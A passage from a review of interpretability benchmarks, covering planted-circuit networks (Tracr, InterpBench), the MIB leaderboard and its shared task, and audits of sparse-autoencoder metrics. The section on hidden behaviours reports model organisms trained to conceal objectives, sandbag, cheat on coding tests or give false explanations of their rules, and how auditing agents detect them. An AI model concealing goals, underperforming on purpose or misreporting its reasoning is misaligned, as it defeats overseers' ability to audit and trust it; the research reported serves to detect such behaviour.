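2. Work out which values each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
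3. Convert each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks whose results it needs.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the shared store of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. Write out the weights.

The finished model has 14 dimensions in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. The calculation needs only one MLP layer and one attention layer, but the compiler's fixed layout adds two more layers that do nothing.

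Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their automatic circuit finder, on two Tracr models. The correct circuits in these models are known exactly, but the models are very different from trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to squeeze many features into the same dimensions. A circuit finder that works on Tracr models might therefore fail on trained networks.

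Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make more realistic networks by training them to follow Tracr's programs. They assigned each part of a program to an attention head or MLP layer in a new network and left some heads unassigned. During training, they replaced one of the program's internal values with its value from another input, made the same replacement in the assigned part of the network, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the network's. This method, interchange intervention training, already existed, but it never tested the unassigned parts, so the network could compute part of the answer there.

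Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a second penalty, which they added up over pairs of inputs b and s:

Loss(y_b, IntInv(M, b, s, V))

Here M is the network, V is an unassigned part and y_b is the right answer for b. IntInv is the network's output for b when V takes its value from s. The penalty is large if changing V makes the answer wrong, so training pushes the network to keep the calculation in the assigned parts. The researchers kept training until every replacement, in both assigned and unassigned parts, gave the right result on their validation data.

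Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program networks to compare circuit finders.

The researchers scored each method by its edge AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve for connections. A strict threshold keeps only the connections the method ranks as most important, and a looser one keeps more. At each threshold, the researchers calculated the share of true connections the method kept and the share of false ones it kept. The curve plots the first share against the second. If a method gives every connection a score, the area is the chance that a random true connection scores higher than a random false one. For example, a network with two true connections and three false ones has six true–false pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly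 scores 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1.

ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004, although Conmy and colleagues had found no clear winner when they compared the two methods using hand-made circuits. ACDC's scores did not differ significantly from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. That method estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients averaged over several steps. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a small change. Plain edge attribution patching, which skips the averaging, did badly.

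The training may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the networks followed the program perfectly. Subnetwork Probing and plain edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, so they may have lost to ACDC partly because of this training.

Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their models were in two ways. In an example they plotted, the weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than those of a Tracr model. When the researchers disabled everything ACDC had rejected, the changes in accuracy also followed those of ordinary networks more closely.

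In a third check, setting unassigned parts to zero changed the networks' outputs, although replacing them with averages did not. The researchers conceded that the planted circuits might not be entirely accurate, but noted that many people consider zeroing unreliable. Miller and colleagues had already found that test results for circuits discovered by hand also depend on how the test disables components.

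Each network is also tiny and runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because the networks had too few features to find. SynthSAEBench later addressed this gap with artificial data. MIB includes one InterpBench network, so one of MIB's tasks has a known answer.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

By 2025, researchers were planting behaviours in large language models to create what they call "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to please the reward models that grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

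Three of the four teams found the planted objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques the teams used. The result therefore shows that people can find a planted objective, but not how much any one tool helped.

Blind games are also difficult to turn into a benchmark, because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, whose game involved models that deliberately perform below their ability. With ten models and one team of investigators, they could not estimate how often each technique would work. SAEs and some probes looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after learning which models were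 sandbagging, and they did not consider this strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in the game.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, arguing against AI regulation and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it when asked.

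The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in twelve of the thirteen configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of target and configuration.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools worked entirely from outside the model and used a second AI model to write many varied prompts:

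- Having the target continue plain text, without the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message gave 53.2%.
- Supplying the first words of its reply gave 51.6%.

When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

Five tools read or changed the model's activations. Two were kinds of steering, which adds numbers to the activations to push the output in some direction. The others were SAEs, the logit lens (which translates activations partway through the model into words) and an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations in plain language). These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which the researchers had trained on documents and given the weaker training against disclosure. On models with the stronger training,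 the average was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did worst, at 22.3% overall, because the models often described faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

Access to the model's internals therefore did not work better than good questioning. SAEs did help in some cases, such as a model that opposed AI regulation, where they increased successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the prompt-generating tools succeeded in 15. An agent can also fail to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about competitive programming, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench scores a tool together with the agent using it, so a stronger agent might produce a different ranking.

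Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had reached the opposite result with 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and took the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An agent with this information and five test prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts and no access to activations did so for 39%.

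*Pando* helps explain when looking inside a model is worthwhile. Its 720 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a planted rule. An investigating agent sees ten decisions and must predict others. Some of the models were trained to explain their rule correctly, some were trained to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it at all.

When the explanations were true, the agent reached 81.8% accuracy by asking for them, compared with 79.4% using the best internal tool. When they were false, its accuracy from asking fell to 73.1%, below the 75.0% it achieved from the ten decisions alone, but it still reached 78.7% with the best internal tool, relevance patching. Relevance patching and the other tool that helped both use gradients to estimate how much each detail of the input affects the decision. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing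 gave no reliable benefit.

An analysis of the scores suggests this is because the SAE and logit-lens tools mostly registered which details were present, and revealed little about which ones the model used to decide. Whether the planted rule used a detail, such as the car's colour, explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3% for the SAE and logit-lens tools.

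### Whether planted answers can be realistic

Zach Furman and an InterpBench author debated online how far to trust such results. Furman argued that interpretability lacks the kind of score that quickly exposes bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. As a warning, Furman recalled a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip and produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip worked. The InterpBench author suggested testing methods on networks with known answers, so that the only remaining problem would be making those networks realistic enough.

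Furman replied that this problem might be hard to avoid. Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the normal way learned the algorithm they expect. They can force it to learn a particular algorithm, but then the training or the algorithm may be unlike anything in an ordinary network. Furman still thought the approach very valuable. The disagreement was over whether a good enough benchmark could let researchers improve methods mainly by raising a score, as they do with language models.

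Minder and colleagues' results support Furman's worry. They attributed the clues in their models to overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the models carried traces of it even when they processed unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount of general text, their agents' average grades fell to the level given for identifying only the broad subject, or lower. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The agents' 91% success rate therefore came from models that were unusually easy to interpret.

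Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirk was much easier for interpretability tools to detect in some models than in others. It was often hardest to detect when the researchers had worked it into the data from the model's original training process, the most realistic of the seven methods.

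They also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Mixing in general text was an unreliable remedy. It made the quirk harder for the oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

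The evidence so far suggests that planted behaviours are too easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs of the opposite problem. Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of a model, and they suspected that this damage affects interpretability tools. They retrained the rules from 80 of *Pando*'s models into fresh copies of the original model, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The published versions had kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining recovered much of the loss.

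The logit lens improved most at finding the planted rule in the models that had regained the most general ability. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, its success also correlated strongly (0.76) with general knowledge. These are only correlations, but they suggest the logit lens may have done badly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

Wang, Bau and Wallace propose blending the retrained model's weights with the original's:

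W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the model with the planted behaviour, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Lowering q brings the model closer to the original but weakens the behaviour, so researchers have to find a value that keeps the model close enough to the original and the behaviour strong enough.

The evidence confirms that forced training can change which tools seem to work, but the bias has no consistent direction. A damaged model may be a harder test than a healthy one, which weakens the argument in *Pando* that failure on an artificial test is informative. Szablewski and colleagues, like Sheshadri and colleagues, recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways to reveal results that depend on a single training method. Researchers can measure how closely a model organism resembles the model they started from, but they have no comparable way to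 check its resemblance to a model that developed the same fault by itself, because that would require a natural fault whose mechanism they already knew.

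## A common leaderboard for locating circuits and concepts

Researchers can check a method exactly by planting an answer in a network, but only if they have built or altered that network themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in April 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. It compares methods by intervening on the parts of the model that each method selects. Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe led its 23 authors, from Northeastern University, the Technion, Stanford, MIT and several other institutions.

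Mueller and colleagues called a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". With their benchmark, MIB, they claimed that a method should locate the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour or a concept, and that interventions should confirm the result. The first of its two tracks, circuit localisation, tests how well methods locate the components and connections that carry out a task. The second, causal variable localisation, tests how well they locate where a model represents one concept, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

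MIB and similar tests cover only part of what the case studies did. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that these tests evaluate where a circuit is, while explaining what its parts do still largely requires human analysis. Under MIB's rules, Wang and colleagues would get credit for choosing the right 26 attention heads, but not for discovering that some of them copy names.

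### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Both tracks use the same four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose the Mary-and-John task and two-digit arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because they had hardly been studied. One of these less-studied tasks consists of 260 multiple-choice questions about colours that already contain the answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of real school science questions with an easy and a hard version.

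In a footnote, Mueller and colleagues warned that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". Researchers might adjust a method until it scores well on sentences about Mary and John without making it better at explaining other behaviour. An improvement that also appears on new tasks and models is more likely to be real.

The four models are GPT-2 small from 2019 and three from 2024: Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers left out combinations of model and task in which the model does badly, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the colour questions right and appears only in the Mary-and-John task. The circuit track has eleven combinations, plus a small network with a planted circuit, trained by the InterpBench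 method.

Each question comes with several fixed counterfactuals, and the Mary-and-John sentences have eight. For circuits, MIB uses the one that replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that no name appears twice and the sentence has no right answer. For concepts, it uses versions that swap the names or their positions, so researchers can test whether a method distinguishes names from positions. In the multiple-choice tasks, the counterfactuals move the correct option, change the letters beside the options, or do both.

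### Two ways to score a circuit

MIB's circuit scores are based on faithfulness, f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)), where m measures the preference for the right answer in the circuit C, the empty circuit ∅, and the full model N. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the full model's preference and 1 if it recovers exactly all of it.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model do a task. Others wanted every part with a strong effect, including parts that make the model do worse, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. The benchmark therefore has two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

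CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the network's connections. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Both metrics cover many circuit sizes, so a method's score does not depend on the cut-off its inventor chose.

MIB estimates both areas from the nine circuits an entrant submits and the full network, using the trapezoidal rule, which averages neighbouring values and multiplies by the distance between them. A shorter example uses four sizes:

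| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, f | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

CPR = 0.1 × (0 + 0.6)/2 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.03 + 0.36 + 0.55 = 0.94

CMD = 0.1 × (1 + 0.4)/2 + 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.24

The circuit with half the connections prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse. If many circuits overshoot like this, CPR rises above 1. The highest CPR among the original baselines was 3.70, for the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2, meaning those circuits recovered 3.7 times the full model's preference, averaged over all sizes. A score that high shows that the method is good at finding parts that promote the right answer, but also that the circuits behave very differently from the full model.

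The method with a CPR of 3.70 also has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model, but the two values come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues kept the connections with the highest scores, and for CMD they kept those with the largest absolute scores. One set of circuits couldn't produce both values, because CMD is always at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, which here is 2.70.

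The two areas also give large circuits a lot of weight. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last step, from half the network to all of it, covers half the scale. Randomly chosen circuits in GPT-2 small get the same scores. Circuits with under a tenth of the connections, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, cover only a tenth of the scale.

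Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show that this weighting can reverse a ranking. They compared two methods' faithfulness curves for a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B. The first method recovered the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovered nothing until it had about 1% of the components, then overshot. The second method scored higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and slightly better on CMD. But the first scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59, on the researchers' own summary metric, which gives small circuits more weight and no credit for overshooting.

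### The first circuit results

Most of the circuit baselines estimate how much patching each connection would change the output. Doing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of a connection from component u to component v as

(a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

The first factor is the difference between u's activation on the original input and on the counterfactual. The second is the gradient of m, the preference for the right answer, with respect to v's input. The estimate is fast but assumes that the gradient stays constant over a large change. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the counterfactual and the original. EAP-IG-inputs takes those points only at the model's input, while the slower EAP-IG-activations takes them at each layer.

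The table gives some of the baseline results. The first column of scores is edge AUROC on the network with a planted circuit, where 1 is perfect. The other columns are CMD, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | Llama-3.1, colours | Llama-3.1, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
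| EAP, patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, patching with counterfactuals | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG-inputs was the best method on average. They took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field, since integrated gradients refined an earlier technique and outperformed it on most combinations.

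When the benchmark appeared, CMD scores on the familiar tasks already left little room for improvement. EAP-IG-inputs scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task in all four models and 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1. The multiple-choice tasks in Llama-3.1 left more room, which supports the decision to include tasks that nobody had been working on.

Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random at recovering the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggested that they had used too few examples, because the method is so slow, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

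Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of this from the Mary-and-John circuit. Patching the Name Mover Heads reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by only 0.14, because the Backup Name Mover Heads compensated. Patching the backups reduced it by 0.74, so a ranking based on these effects would put the backups first. When the researchers averaged over tests that held other heads at their normal values to stop them compensating, the Name Movers ranked first, with an effect of 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. Their method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads together instead of one by one.

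The planted circuit and CMD also rank methods differently. EAP with averages recovered the planted circuit better than EAP-IG-inputs, but had about nine times the CMD on GPT-2 small. One small network isn't enough to tell which ranking is right. However, Mueller and colleagues said they expected methods that patch with counterfactuals to do better on faithfulness, because the test patches the same way. Miller and colleagues had found that circuit scores depend on whether the search and the test use the same procedure. MIB gives every method the same test, which still favors methods that resemble it.

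### Finding where a model stores a concept

In the causal-variable track, researchers start with an algorithm that the model might be using and try to find where it stores one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column to the tens column. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, while in 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. Someone who works out 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gets 32 instead of 42.

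The test makes the same swap inside the model. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the features that supposedly represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, it matches the algorithm's prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others developed before MIB, does not assume that a concept occupies particular neurons. It looks for a set of directions in the space of activations and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

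h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

The activation h_base comes from the question the model is answering, and h_source comes from the counterfactual. P keeps the part of an activation along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. Training adjusts the directions so that the swap produces the algorithm's answer as often as possible. MIB's version uses 16 directions for the carry.

MIB also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a method can separate a model's representations of a city's country, continent and main language. If a method has correctly located where the model represents the country, replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's should change the model's answer about the country from France to Japan but leave its answer about the language as French. The answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the other half, so replacing the entire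 activation does badly.

The other baselines use a trained mask to select which features to swap from a ready-made set. That set may be the activation's raw dimensions, its principal components (the directions along which the data varies most) or the features of a publicly available sparse autoencoder (SAE). The table shows accuracy averaged across the layers of Gemma-2, from figures Arad and colleagues published in November 2025.

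| Method | Position of the correct colour | Continent | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 75% | 57% | 31% |
| Raw dimensions | 63% | 66% | 53% | 33% |
| Principal components | 52% | 63% | 47% | 32% |
| SAE features | 51% | 64% | 49% | 32% |
| Whole activation | 44% | 48% | 49% | 29% |

DAS was the best method overall, as expected, since its training maximises the same accuracy that the benchmark measures. The SAE result drew more attention. Researchers had spent heavily on training SAEs because they expected the features to be more meaningful than raw dimensions, but in MIB the features were usually no better and often worse. On the project's website, Mueller and colleagues describe SAEs as highly variable, sometimes approaching the best method and sometimes the worst.

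One detail of the test may have lowered the scores of SAEs. An SAE reproduces an activation imperfectly, and MIB leaves the part it fails to reproduce unchanged during a swap. If that part contains some of the information about the continent, the model keeps the old information as well as receiving the new. A method would then lose points for what the SAE's dictionary lacks, even if it had chosen the best features available. This penalty is fair for testing whether SAEs capture the concept, but less useful for judging the features themselves.

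A month later, Dana Arad, who had worked on MIB, partly defended SAEs as lead author of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). Another benchmark, AxBench, had found that even simple methods steered models better than SAEs. Arad's team argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Researchers usually pick a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but that text turned out to be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output. Choosing features by their influence on the output closed most of the gap with the simple methods.

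This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs as steering tools, but it does not explain their results in MIB. MIB's mask already selects features by their effect on the output, because training rewards swaps that produce the right answer. The best way to choose features for steering is also unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best approach, and suggests including similar features that an SAE has split apart.

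For the carry variable in Gemma-2, no method did much better than the 26% that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports for randomly chosen directions. Mueller and colleagues acknowledged that the models might not represent a carry at all, or might represent it in a way these methods can't find. If the models don't represent a carry, a low score is the correct result, and a high score would be a reason to doubt the method. The leaderboard has no way to give credit for concluding that a proposed variable does not exist.

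The track also leaves out questions that the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested how much this matters in Gemma-2, using ARC's easy science questions. They trained one set of directions on the official answers and another on the model's own probabilities for the four options, then copied the representation of the answer from one question to another. When the model had been wrong about the first question, the directions trained on its probabilities transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those trained on official answers. The directions trained on probabilities therefore tracked the model's own answers more closely, but they scored slightly lower on MIB's measure, 70.0% against 71.5%.

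*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also scrutinizes high DAS scores, in this case on CausalGym, a benchmark that measures how much an intervention changes a model's grammatical choices. DAS typically scored two to three times as high as replacing the entire activation, even though the entire activation contains everything DAS could swap. The paper attributes this to training that rewards larger effects, which teaches DAS to exaggerate a change instead of reproducing it. MIB mostly counts whether the answer matches, so it doesn't reward exaggeration, but it can't detect it either.

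### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP's shared task in summer 2025 was the first real test of whether outside researchers would improve on the baselines. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal-variable track.

These numbers overstate how many separate groups took part. According to the references in Arad and colleagues, the causal-variable team shared eight of its nine members with one of the circuit teams. Another circuit team included Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who both helped organise the shared task and write MIB. Organisers commonly compete in a small field, and the team published its method, but this means that only two groups without an organiser entered.

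In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, an approach known as ensembling. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG give each connection. Averaging helps if the methods make different errors, because some cancel out. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to provide a first guess for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections it can remove. Starting from a reasonable guess saves time and can lead to a better circuit. A hybrid ensemble averages the results of all four methods.

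Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, whose team included two organisers, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to choose connections. They noticed that a connection could seem helpful in one sample of sentences and harmful in another. They therefore used bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the training sentences, rescoring the connections on each, and discarding any whose score kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful connections and filled the rest with the strongest connections of either sign. Finally, they used an optimisation program to choose the whole circuit at once instead of adding one connection at a time.

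Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the input to the output. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, removes one path's contribution without affecting the others, whereas patching a single connection affects every path that runs through it.

The table shows CPR on the private test set for seven of the eleven combinations. A dash means that there was no score.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Gemma-2, names | Llama-3.1, names | Qwen-2.5, colours | Gemma-2, colours | Llama-3.1, colours |
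|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching (baseline) | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Scoring single neurons, with integrated gradients (baseline) | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | – | – | 0.79 | – | – |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | – | – | 1.16 | – | – |
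| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – | 1.19 | – | – |
| Bootstrapped edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 1.22 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.45 | – | – |

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the hybrid ensemble scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, the best baseline on average. Its gain over exact patching, which had already reached 2.30, was much smaller. Both baselines had scored higher on the private set in the April paper, with EAP-IG-inputs at 2.07 and exact patching at 2.39, just short of the ensemble's new record. Between the two publications, the organisers reduced the private set for this task from 10,000 sentences to 1,000, which may account for some of the difference.

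Scores on the colour questions were even less stable, perhaps because the private set has only 50 of them. The CPR of EAP-IG-activations on Llama-3.1 fell from 1.40 in April to 0.79 in November. Neither publication gives margins of error for its circuit scores, so readers can't tell whether a small lead reflects a real difference. For example, the hybrid leads EAP-IG-inputs by 0.03 on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5.

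The best method varied with the model and task. Isolating Path Effects beat EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 small but did little better than random circuits on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Scoring single neurons instead of connections was generally weak on the Mary-and-John task but worked best on the colour questions in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Rankings also changed with the metric. On Llama-3.1's colour questions, bootstrapped edge selection had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD of 0.45 was about three times as bad. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

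Missing scores make it harder to rank the methods overall. BlackboxNLP let teams choose which models and tasks to enter, and each ensemble had scores for only three of the eleven combinations. Some teams may have run out of memory, time or computing power before the deadline, but the organisers did not measure how much of these each method used. On the three combinations that all the circuit teams entered, the hybrid ensemble had an average CPR of 1.83, and bootstrapped edge selection tied with EAP-IG-inputs at 1.55. If each method's average covers every combination it entered, bootstrapped edge selection rises to 1.74, mainly because any good method scores high on the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

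The organisers reported no results for any entry on the network with a planted circuit, which was the only circuit test with a known answer. The April results had shown that this test could give different results from the other tests. Entrants could therefore produce circuits with better CPR and CMD, but the competition didn't establish whether those circuits were closer to the ones the models actually use.

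In the causal-variable track, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training, which let it combine features in ways that straight directions can't. On RAVEL's questions in Llama-3.1, their simpler version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. These gains were much larger and more consistent than those in the circuit track. But for the carry variable in Llama-3.1, the same version scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS.

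Arad and colleagues nevertheless advised caution, citing work by Denis Sutter and colleagues showing that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any concept in a network, including concepts the network does not use. Such a method could learn to calculate the answer itself, as an overly powerful probe can. Hirlimann's simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which is some reassurance, but the organisers still wanted more checks before accepting that the methods had found variables the model uses.

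### Use since the competition

There seems to be no published count of leaderboard entries since the shared task. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis noted that the leaderboard had no causal-variable entry for the arithmetic task. They also found that baseline scores for that task differed between versions of the MIB paper, and used the latest scores because they could reproduce them from the released code. BlackboxNLP announced a Reproducibility Challenge for 2026.

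Researchers have continued to use MIB's data and scoring code. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies relevance patching, which had also done well in *Pando*, to the five circuit tasks for Llama-3.1. The method had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper took the competing methods' scores from the original MIB publication instead of rerunning every method. Before common benchmarks, this comparison would have meant reimplementing each competing method, with the risk of making mistakes.

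Such comparisons can still be unfair, as Muratore and Mathis found with their own method. DAS needs a complete algorithm to work out what each swap should produce, whereas their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. It reads the expected answer from the model. At the best layer, their method matched or beat DAS's published scores in all but two of their comparisons on the multiple-choice and arithmetic tasks. But they had trained it for longer and on more varied pairs of questions. When they gave DAS the same data and training, the two methods performed about equally well. MIB standardizes the test but not the effort put into each method, and Mueller and colleagues had said they did not tune their causal-variable baselines exhaustively.

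Vaidyanathan and colleagues used MIB's public test questions to compare JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution, another method from 2026. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, out of a possible 12. In separate tests on Qwen3-1.7B, they also removed circuits from the model and measured the effect on the intended task and on other tasks. One version of EAP-IG found heads whose removal disrupted the intended task as much as the best methods did, but on three of the five tasks, removing them harmed the other tasks even more. MIB's scores would not reveal this because MIB tests circuits without the rest of the model and never tests the model with the circuit removed.

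The benchmark seems to have added no newer models in 2026. The MIB experiments in *Slaying the Hydra* and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* used models from the original set, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues had to devise their own tests to include Qwen3. Keeping the models fixed makes new scores comparable with old ones, but methods developed in late 2026 are still compared on models of at most 8 billion parameters, the newest of which dates from 2024.

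## Test suites for sparse autoencoders and the audits of their metrics

MIB compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other ways of locating a concept, and SAE features usually did no better than raw activations. Researchers who build SAEs also need to compare them with each other to tell whether a new design produces a better dictionary. Before common test suites existed, they mostly relied on two proxy metrics, sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

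### Reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers call an SAE's dictionary items latents, to distinguish them from the features the language model really uses. Sparsity, or L0, is the average number of latents active at once. One common measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If H is 2, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 95%, of the loss. Researchers designed most new SAEs to recover more of the loss at the same L0.

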